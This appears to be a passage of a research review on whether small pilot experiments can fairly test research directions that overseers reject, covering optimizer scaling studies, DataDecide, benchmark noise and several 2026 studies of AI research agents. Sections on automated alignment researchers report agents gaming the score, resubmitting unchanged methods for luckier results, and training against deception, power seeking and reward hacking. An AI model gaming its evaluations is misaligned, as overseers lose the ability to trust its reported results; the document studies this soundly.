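Some of the best evidence of shrinking gains comes from optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models, and researchers have proposed many replacements, claiming they train models up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to 520 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They measured speedup as how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

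The best optimizer reached about 1.4 times the speed of a well-tuned AdamW at 130 million parameters, roughly 1.3 times at the next sizes up, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, the advantage no longer showed up in benchmark scores. Muon, one of the best new optimizers, averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

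A pilot at 130 million parameters would have correctly found that Muon trains faster at that size. If overseers then adopted it for a much larger model because they expected a 40% speedup, they might get a small gain or none.

Researchers disagree about how much the gains shrink. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared five optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that fitting a separate curve to each optimizer is an unreliable way to compare them. When they refitted the curves leaving out one run at a time, one of AdamW's constants, estimated at 4,966, had a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different constants can produce almost the same curve within the measured range but different predictions beyond it. The 7-billion-parameter prediction for Muon relied on this kind of separate fit.

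Volkova and colleagues then required all five optimizers to share the same exponents, which cut the error in predicting the 1.5-billion-parameter results by more than half. In this version, using Muon was equivalent to training AdamW on 2.1 times as much data in one family of models and 1.4 times as much in another. But sharing exponents fixes each optimizer's advantage at the same multiple of data for every model size, so this version also can't settle whether the advantage shrinks as models grow.

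Poor tuning may also account for some of the shrinkage. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for their largest models by extrapolating from smaller ones, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. If Muon's settings were further from the best ones than AdamW's were, its speedup would look too small. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found, according to Volkova and colleagues, that the gains from optimizers such as Muon can vanish when researchers scale the settings incorrectly. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the drop from 1.4 to 1.3 occurred at sizes where Wen and colleagues had tuned every optimizer directly. They also note that the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model, used a variant of Muon, so at least one team considered it worthwhile for a major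 training run.

### Gains that came from a weak baseline

Many of the claimed speedups were misleading even at small scale. Researchers had often compared new optimizers with AdamW running on settings copied from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in those settings could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer with no real advantage could therefore have seemed twice as fast as AdamW.

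A flaw in the surrounding code can have the same effect. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in their own tests on models below 500 million parameters.

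Under-tuning causes false positives when it affects the baseline and false negatives when it affects the new method. The same study has an example of how a false negative could happen. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, but an optimizer called Kron needed about 0.5 to beat it. An AI that kept AdamW's value to make the comparison "fair" could easily have rejected Kron.

### Rankings that depend on when and how the AI trains

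The standard amount of training data for a model is about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter. Muon was the best optimizer when Wen and colleagues trained on one to four times that amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. The speedup from all three optimizers grew with more data but shrank with larger models. In a pilot that uses a small model and little data, the model's size can therefore exaggerate the speedup while the short training understates it.

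Training a full-size model and stopping early might seem to an AI like a way around the problem, but it is a risky way to compare optimizers. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times during this phase. Many optimizers improved quickly at first and then levelled off, so the one with the lowest loss early in a run sometimes no longer had the lowest loss at the end.

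The best optimizer can also depend on the batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a language model on about 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. Soap had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but with batches of 2 million it came third and another optimizer, Shampoo, had the lowest loss.

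Dang and colleagues explain such reversals with a simplified model in which the loss is a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Plain gradient descent moves slowly along the shallow directions. Newton's method takes larger steps there, which speeds up progress but also magnifies the random noise in each update. Gradient descent therefore does better with small batches, which give many noisy updates, and Newton's method does better with large batches, which give fewer but cleaner ones. They prove that the ranking can reverse this way even when both methods have the best possible learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries part of each update into the next).

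This matters for an exploratory budget because batch size partly depends on hardware. A large training run is spread over many chips and needs big batches to use them fully, while an AI with one GPU will probably use small ones. Wen and colleagues think batch size largely explains why their results differ from a 2025 comparison by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, which ranked the optimizers AdEMaMix and Mars above Muon. The most thoroughly tuned runs in that comparison used batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. AdEMaMix and Mars both smooth out noise in the updates, which helps most when batches are small. The explanation is tentative because the two teams also tuned differently, but an AI might reject Muon simply because it had only one GPU.

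### How often small runs pick the better dataset

These examples show that small experiments can mislead, but not how often. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate for comparisons of training data. It trained language models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For every pair of datasets, it then checked whether the one with the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at a small size also scored higher at 1 billion parameters.

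Results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, because the amount of data grew in proportion to model size. If a rejected direction and its baseline were like two datasets drawn at random from the 25, a pilot of this kind would miss about one in five directions that are better than the baseline and pass about one in five that are worse.

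A typical pilot might do worse than 80%. Accuracy rose steadily with compute, so a smaller experiment would be less reliable. Some of the 25 datasets were also very different from each other, and a pair that differs only slightly is harder to rank. The 80% figure is for a roughly sevenfold increase in model size, and the jump from a pilot to a leading model would be much larger. Nobody can afford to train 25 leading models to measure the error rate for that jump, since even this study took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

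Magnusson and colleagues saw the curves for different datasets cross frequently, but they found it hard to tell true crossings from random variation, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from each. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation across repeated runs on the same dataset could be as high as 2 percentage points, even at 1 billion parameters. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several model sizes, which in principle should reveal crossings that a single size misses. None of them picked the better dataset more often than a single-size comparison with the same compute.

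Stopping early was less of a problem for comparing datasets than for comparing optimizers. Results from a partly trained model predicted the better dataset about as well as results from a smaller, fully trained model that used the same compute. This may be because every dataset was tested with the same optimizer and the same kind of learning-rate schedule, which left fewer factors that could change the datasets' ranking late in training.

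### Which measurements make small runs trustworthy

The 80% figure is an average, and results varied widely between benchmarks. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful predictions with about 100,000 times less compute than the full-size run. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predicted little until compute was close to that of the full-size run.

An AI testing an optimizer or a new architecture can often compare losses directly instead of using benchmarks, since models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they have the same loss. But Lourie and colleagues warn that this relationship fails when the training data change. The results of a pilot of a new dataset therefore depend much more on the choice of benchmark.

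*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the *DataDecide* models to study what makes a benchmark reliable. They measured signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. They measured noise as how much one model's score varies over the last few saved versions of its training run, relative to its average. The ratio of signal to noise correlated strongly (0.79) with how often small and large models ranked datasets in the same order, though neither measure was a good predictor alone. An AI can calculate this ratio from small models before it decides which benchmark to trust.

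Changing how a benchmark is scored can also help a great deal. The usual method is to count correct answers. Heineman and colleagues instead measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion (guessing would give about 50%):

| Benchmark | Counting correct answers | Probability of the correct answer |
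|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73% | 73% |
| Average score on 30 tasks | 77% | 84% |

Small pilot models solve very few mathematics problems, so the number they get right depends mostly on luck. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can rise long before it gets the problem right. An idea that improves mathematical ability might therefore show no benefit in a pilot that only counts correct answers, even if it raised those probabilities.

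However, the improvement for mathematics is less useful than it looks. Heineman and colleagues applied the new scoring to the large models as well as the small ones, so the prediction became easier partly because its target changed. On two mathematics benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' probabilities predicted large models' probabilities in more than 80% of pairs, but were barely better than chance at predicting which large model would solve more problems. For programming, the small models' probabilities did predict which large model would produce more correct programs. An AI testing a mathematics dataset could therefore reliably predict its effect on a larger model's probabilities and still not know whether that model would solve more problems.

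### Are rejected ideas more dependent on scale?

The one study that measured a rate found small experiments right about four times out of five, so the evidence doesn't support distrusting them in general. The errors go both ways. Genre information looked bad in a small test but helped at full scale, while new optimizers looked better in small tests than in large ones. Small-scale testing would unfairly lower an AI's record only if false negatives outweighed false positives among the directions its overseers rejected. None of these studies separated rejected ideas from approved ones, so there is no direct evidence that rejected ideas depend more on scale.

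Small experiments may be especially likely to underrate the good directions among those overseers have rejected, because overseers often judge a proposal by how similar ideas did in earlier small experiments. Suppose 20 of 100 directions would work at full scale, and small experiments correctly classify 80% of the good directions and 80% of the bad ones. If overseers approve every direction that does well in a small experiment, they approve 16 good directions and 16 bad ones. They reject the other 68, including 4 good ones that did badly in small experiments.

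If scale caused all the errors, a pilot that repeats those small experiments will fail for all 68 rejected directions. It will record a hit rate of zero, although 4 of the directions, about 6%, are good. If noise caused some of the errors, new runs would identify some of those 4. The 16 bad directions that the overseers approved would cause less confusion, because full-scale work would eventually expose them.

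Overseers can also reject an idea because they expect its small-scale gains to disappear at full scale. Someone who has seen several new optimizers lose their advantage in larger models may turn down the next one despite excellent small-scale results. A small pilot will then probably succeed, and the AI will get credit for a disagreement in which the overseer was right. The direction of the error therefore depends on why the overseers rejected the idea, so they could record their reasons when they make the decision. To find out which case is more common, they could test a random sample of approved and rejected directions at two model sizes and check which group improves more relative to the baseline at the larger size.

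## What happened when AI researchers pursued ideas people expected to fail?

Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 come closest to showing how doubted ideas do when an AI has time to develop them. In the first, AI agents spent days on a set of research directions, some of which the human researchers had expected to fail. In the second, agents competed with experienced safety researchers, but the humans' ideas, rather than the agents', got a single low-budget trial. Both experiments concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and both used problems on which a computer could score every attempt, unlike the open questions that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave their agents.

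### A strong student with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (not the team that compared optimizers) gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small language model, the teacher, labels training examples but makes many mistakes. The agents have to use those labels to train a larger, more capable model, the student, to do better than its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

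In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR, which EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score on a test, "student" is the larger model's score after training with the teacher's help, and "ceiling" is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that only matches the teacher has a PGR of 0.

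Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. They had a head start because they received the researchers' code for the earlier methods. They also shared findings and code as they worked.

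Each agent also received a different starting direction, which the researchers deliberately kept vague. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives two examples. The researchers suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another change how much weight each training example gets. The agents worked out the methods themselves. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in "many directions the authors had expected to fail".

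### What the successes looked like

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93, but they don't say which ones came from directions they had doubted. They call one of these methods, overlap density, "alien". It favours training examples whose labels fit the student's internal representations before any training, which mainly means that examples the student represents similarly have the same label. The student then trains only on the best half of the examples, and this method scored 0.75.

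Another of the five closely resembled a method that had failed. The two researchers tuned four methods by hand, including training on the labels about which the teacher was most confident, and none scored above 0.23. An agent began similarly, with the most confident half of the labels, but then continued training on all of them at half the learning rate and scored 0.68. Someone who had seen only the first result could reasonably have rejected the whole direction.

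These scores are probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test data, and they sometimes gamed the metric in ways the researchers had not foreseen. Results on other tasks are a fairer check. The researchers applied two of the methods to checking mathematics and computer code, allowing changes only to the hyperparameters. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline for code. Its success was therefore not just luck on one test. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

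### How much the doubts count as evidence

Wen and colleagues don't report any forecasts written before the runs, and people can easily remember an idea as having seemed less promising than it did. They also don't say how many directions they doubted or how many of those failed. Four successes out of four doubted directions would reflect much worse on their judgment than four out of eight.

A doubted direction in this study also differs from a rejected one. The researchers supplied the starting directions, so they must have thought each one worth including. The agents did not propose or argue for these directions. If one worked, the researchers had been too pessimistic, but no AI had predicted its success. The agents also changed course during the run and borrowed from one another, so a good final score doesn't prove that the original direction was responsible.

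Each direction also had a generous budget, averaging about 89 hours of an agent's time and $2,000, more than 600 times the cost of one of Kanke's three-dollar experiments. A single training run took up to two hours. The method that scored 0.93 trains 16 copies of the student with different seeds and combines their predictions, so running the finished recipe once could use up an exploratory budget of a few GPU-hours, even without counting the failed attempts that led to it.

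Overseers would need each direction's score after its first few hours to know what a small pilot would have found. Wen and colleagues plot a curve for each agent but don't report those early scores, and the materials they list for release are the test environment, the datasets and the earlier methods, but not the run logs. They do explain how an idea that fails at first can succeed with more time. If a first attempt scores below zero because training became unstable, a search procedure that uses only scores might drop the direction, but an agent can find the problem in the training logs, correct the settings and try again.

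### Failures that more hours might not fix

Even with this budget, two kinds of direction mostly failed: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and in-context learning, in which it learns from examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues blame the small models' limited abilities and think these directions might work on more capable models, but they did not try them on larger ones. If they are right, these failures are false negatives that no number of extra hours on the same models would have prevented.

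In the one attempt to move a method to full scale, the researchers adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from whether the student agrees, and corrects the doubtful ones. Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78, well below the best, although Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production.

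This failure is hard to interpret. The method works only if the student already has fairly clear preferences between answers, and in production these were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers had measured them only by making the model answer A or B with a single token, and they suspect a better way of asking would have helped. The full-scale test therefore suffered from the same lack of tuning that makes small pilots unreliable. Nobody knows yet whether the method's small-scale success was a false positive.

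### When the humans had the small budget

Chen (not the Chen who studied film recommendations), Wen and Kirchner reversed the positions in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. They tested agents on ten alignment failures, bad behaviours such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours, looking for training methods that would reduce it in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

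The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every benchmark to score above zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods under the same rules. These people had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers implemented each idea once, trained it with three seeds, and did not let its author revise it. If these runs had the same 30-minute limit, each human idea got about 1.5 GPU-hours. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, or about 75 GPU-hours,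 and could learn from every result. The humans' ideas were therefore tested much like rejected directions that get a small exploratory budget.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for the seven failures. The scores for human ideas ignore disqualification. The last column compares the agents with the best human idea that was not disqualified, except on power seeking, where the only human idea was disqualified.

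| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Methods agents tried | Agents' best method | Hours until agents led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 163 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 152 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 162 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 221 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 15% | 151 | 79% | 2.8 |
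| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 5 | 0% | 44 | 96% | 0.0 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 170 | 60% | 6.7 |

If the agents had stopped after three hours, they would have led on only two of the seven failures. On social bias, five agents working in parallel took 6.7 hours to find their first method that scored above zero, so a six-hour pilot would have recorded a complete failure. Their best method eventually closed 60% of the gap.

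The scoring rules made early failures more likely. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but damaged the model's general abilities too much, so it officially scored zero. An agent with the same result could have trained the model more gently and tried again.

On deception, where the humans did best, the best human idea and the agents' best method took the same basic approach. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Chen and colleagues say the two methods differed mainly in their refinements, and the human proposal described its settings as starting values to tune. The agents' lead on deception may therefore come more from their extra attempts than from a better idea.

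Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and humans, because the humans could not revise their ideas. They also note that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores tends to be too high, and that researchers at leading labs might have had more time, resources and incentive to develop stronger ideas. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, mostly attempts to get a luckier score by resubmitting an unchanged method, but none of these became a reported result.

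On deception, Anthropic's own summary of the study makes the gap look larger by comparing the agents' 85%, which is the best score from each run averaged over several runs, with 20%, the average for all six human ideas. The summary also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer comparison.

The check on general abilities was weak as well. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These models still passed because the tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, which worked in the agents' favor. A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes general abilities as "largely" preserved and the humans' methods as "one-shot".

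### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues gave the human ideas a larger budget in a further experiment. They started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before trying to improve it, but they could switch if another approach clearly did better. The two groups reached similar scores.

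This doesn't settle how good the human ideas were, because a run could abandon its idea and still score well. In another test, on jailbreaks, seven teams of agents started with one human idea, seven with five different ones and seven with none. No group did clearly better than the others. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three groups mostly settled on a single family of methods. When an AI drifts away from a direction this quickly, its final score is evidence of how well it searches, but only weak evidence of how good the direction is.

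In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. Agents without them soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, still far below 0.97. The difference may come from the tasks, since earlier research on jailbreaks already points to a few effective methods, and agents that read it may find them wherever they start.

Chen and colleagues also did two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, in which the agents could train a method only if another language model judged it surprising enough. On the benchmarks, the winning methods matched or beat those from the ordinary runs. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the unusual method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Two runs are not much evidence, but they give no reason to think surprising ideas usually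 fail when an AI has the budget to develop them.

### Results on larger models

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues applied one of the leading methods from the August study to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it still improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This is good evidence against false positives over this modest range, but it provides no evidence about false negatives because the researchers did not test any of the failed methods on a larger model.

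The successes also depended on using several benchmarks. When one team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. An AI that checks only one measure to save money could easily produce a similar false positive.

Chen and colleagues also let agents search directly on larger models, and they report early scores for these runs. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. After two hours, the best score was 11.2 on the 32-billion model, about half of the final 21.6, and 4.2 on the 72-billion model, about a ninth of the final 38.7. Overseers therefore couldn't use one standard correction to estimate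 final scores from early ones. Each agent had eight GPUs, so even the first two hours took up to 192 GPU-hours per model.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger production model. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released model. The experiment went much better than the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4, perhaps because the AI could adjust its approach while working on the large model instead of relying on a method from a small model.

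### Whose judgment was better?

Neither study shows that the AI was better than people at judging which ideas would work. In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers were wrong to doubt some directions. But a forecast of failure usually assumes a certain amount of effort, and they might have been right about what a few days of human work would achieve. In the August study, the humans' ideas lost after a single attempt each, and once agents could keep working, it made little difference whether they started from a human idea or their own. To compare judgment directly, people and AI would have to forecast the results of the same directions in advance, and each direction would need the same chance of revision.

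Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. On this view, an AI can succeed in directions people doubt because it makes dozens of cheap attempts, even if its first guess is no better than a person's. A small exploratory budget removes that advantage because it covers only the AI's first few guesses, not the repeated revision that led to its best results. On most of the seven failures, those first guesses did not beat the best human idea.

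## How do AI researchers spend a limited research budget?

When a pilot misses a good direction, the exploratory budget may have been too small for anyone to test the idea properly, or the AI may have spent it on the wrong experiments. Overseers can solve the first problem by allowing more GPU-hours, but that may do little about the second. Several studies from 2026 gave agents far more than a few GPU-hours and recorded how they used them, which helps to separate the two problems.

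### Large budgets and early decisions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the research question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The researchers did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights can control separate parts of its personality, such as formality or caution. The other was about how to detect that a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and separate credit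 for GPUs. The papers' authors had helped set these budgets at a level they thought sufficient.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detector paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). Both sets of authors found the agents' starting ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so the ideas were not the main problem. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, often written by hand or altered artificially, and both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. Because they always began with the most ambitious idea, a series of weak tests pushed them towards the least interesting one.

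The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. The first gave some positive results, so the agent stopped exploring after five hours and set the other two aside. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining days checking and rewriting a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues had seen similar haste in practice runs and had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, although a second AI could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

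Both agents could check their spending at any time, and both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The personality agent used just over a third of it and the detector agent about 40%, so the size of the budget can't explain why they dropped their hypotheses so early. The researchers suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from people, who work much more slowly. They also think extra time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, although they didn't measure this. They acknowledge that the human authors had spent much longer on the work and used far more GPU time.

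### "Proof by example"

The detector agent tried several signals from inside the model, such as attention patterns, but none gave a useful warning. It concluded that no internal signal could do better than methods that don't look inside the model. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all others would fail.

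Nguyen also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried really don't work. The individual test results were probably correct, and the mistake was to reject the whole direction because of them. An exploratory budget encourages the same mistake. Overseers reject a direction ("use the model's internal signals"), but a pilot can test only particular versions of it, and when those fail, the whole direction is recorded as a failure.

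The personality agent made a different error. It aimed to show that the traits it trained would also change behaviour it had not trained, including harmful behaviour. An early test found no effect, so it dropped the claim and used more compute to repeat the negative finding on larger models. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought the small training datasets were largely responsible, since such harmful behaviour is hard to produce. If he is right, the agent used the extra compute to confirm the result of a weak test when it could have built a stronger one.

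The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for review, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that six hand-designed statistics could not rule out a whole approach. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses became narrower and less interesting each time the agent discarded one.

The task may have encouraged this. Each agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had no answer, so a negative result was a convenient way to finish.

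### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check whether the software around Opus 4.8 was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding software. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses, and when it began to test one on a larger scale, it had too little left to do so properly. The experiments were again too weak, and the paper again reported a negative finding, although this agent found a dataset with real changes over time instead of relying on artificial ones.

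One agent stopped with money left and another ran out, but both tested their ideas poorly, which suggests that the fault lay in how they divided their effort. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two research questions, and the second model attempted only one of them. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the agents' logs. They released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check.

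### Experiments with a clear target

Agents look much better when someone else has defined the problem and supplied a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight problems typical of AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU. The model under test only designed the experiments and interpreted their results, while a separate agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so the test measured experimental judgment more than programming.

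For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline, then calculated a "compute multiplier" for each model:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores.

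The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), and every 14 months before that. The multipliers varied greatly across problems, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

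The two models from the shadow evaluations also took this test. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.59, so both used compute somewhat less efficiently than the best expert on each problem. Their failure on the NeurIPS questions is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to run experiments. More plausibly, they failed because those questions came without a score, so they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good test and when an idea had failed.

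Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding the scoring method on four of the problems, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the lower figures are unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, a multiplier measured with a clear score probably overstates how well an AI would do at testing a rejected direction without one.

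Even the strong models had habits that would weaken a pilot study. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, one of the top three models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, which leaves its results exposed to the noise described in the earlier power calculation. The experts also cancelled more experiments partway through, about five per attempt compared with fewer than two for Opus 5.5.

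*TasteVal* does not test the choice of problem, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, and that choice is what an AI and its overseers disagree about when the overseers reject a direction. A model could be an efficient experimenter and a poor judge of what to work on, or the reverse. The problems also rewarded skilful use of known methods. None of the 540 submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well a model would test an unfamiliar idea, where poor tuning is likely to do the most harm.

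### How results depend on the size of the budget

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how their results would have changed with less compute by cutting every attempt short, at points from 5 to 40 GPU-hours, and recalculating the multipliers. The ranking of the models hardly changed. With cutoffs of 10 GPU-hours or more, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4.

The calculation cut off the experts' attempts at the same point as the models', so the stable multiplier shows only that a short budget held back both to a similar degree. It doesn't show that 10 hours would have been enough to judge an idea. The models had also planned for 40 hours. An agent that knew it had 5 might have chosen quicker experiments and done better, or it might have rushed.

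The result improved after the first 30 GPU-hours in 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Newer models seem to make better use of a long budget. If so, a small budget hides more of what they could achieve.

However, most of the recent progress has been in speed. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times as good as the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. This ratio has doubled about every 14.6 months and shows no sign of the recent acceleration seen in the compute multiplier. When a budget is too small for anyone to reach their final score, speed matters more than that score, so the pass rate of small pilots could rise faster than the quality of an AI's finished research.

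*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that tried to improve a language model by changing its training data, its training settings and the software through which it uses tools. Doubling the agents' budget from $500 to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark. Four comparisons can't establish how much extra money helps, but they fit the other evidence that agents with a well-defined target can usually make use of a larger budget.

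An AI can also get more from the same GPU-hours by thinking for longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while an experiment ran, it used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no gain. The model searched the literature more widely, and it often predicted results and wrote down what would make it stop an experiment. An exploratory budget that limits only GPU time would allow this, but one that also limits the cost of running the AI might not.

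### An AI that dropped a method known to work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, trains a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked it to beat a strong existing method.

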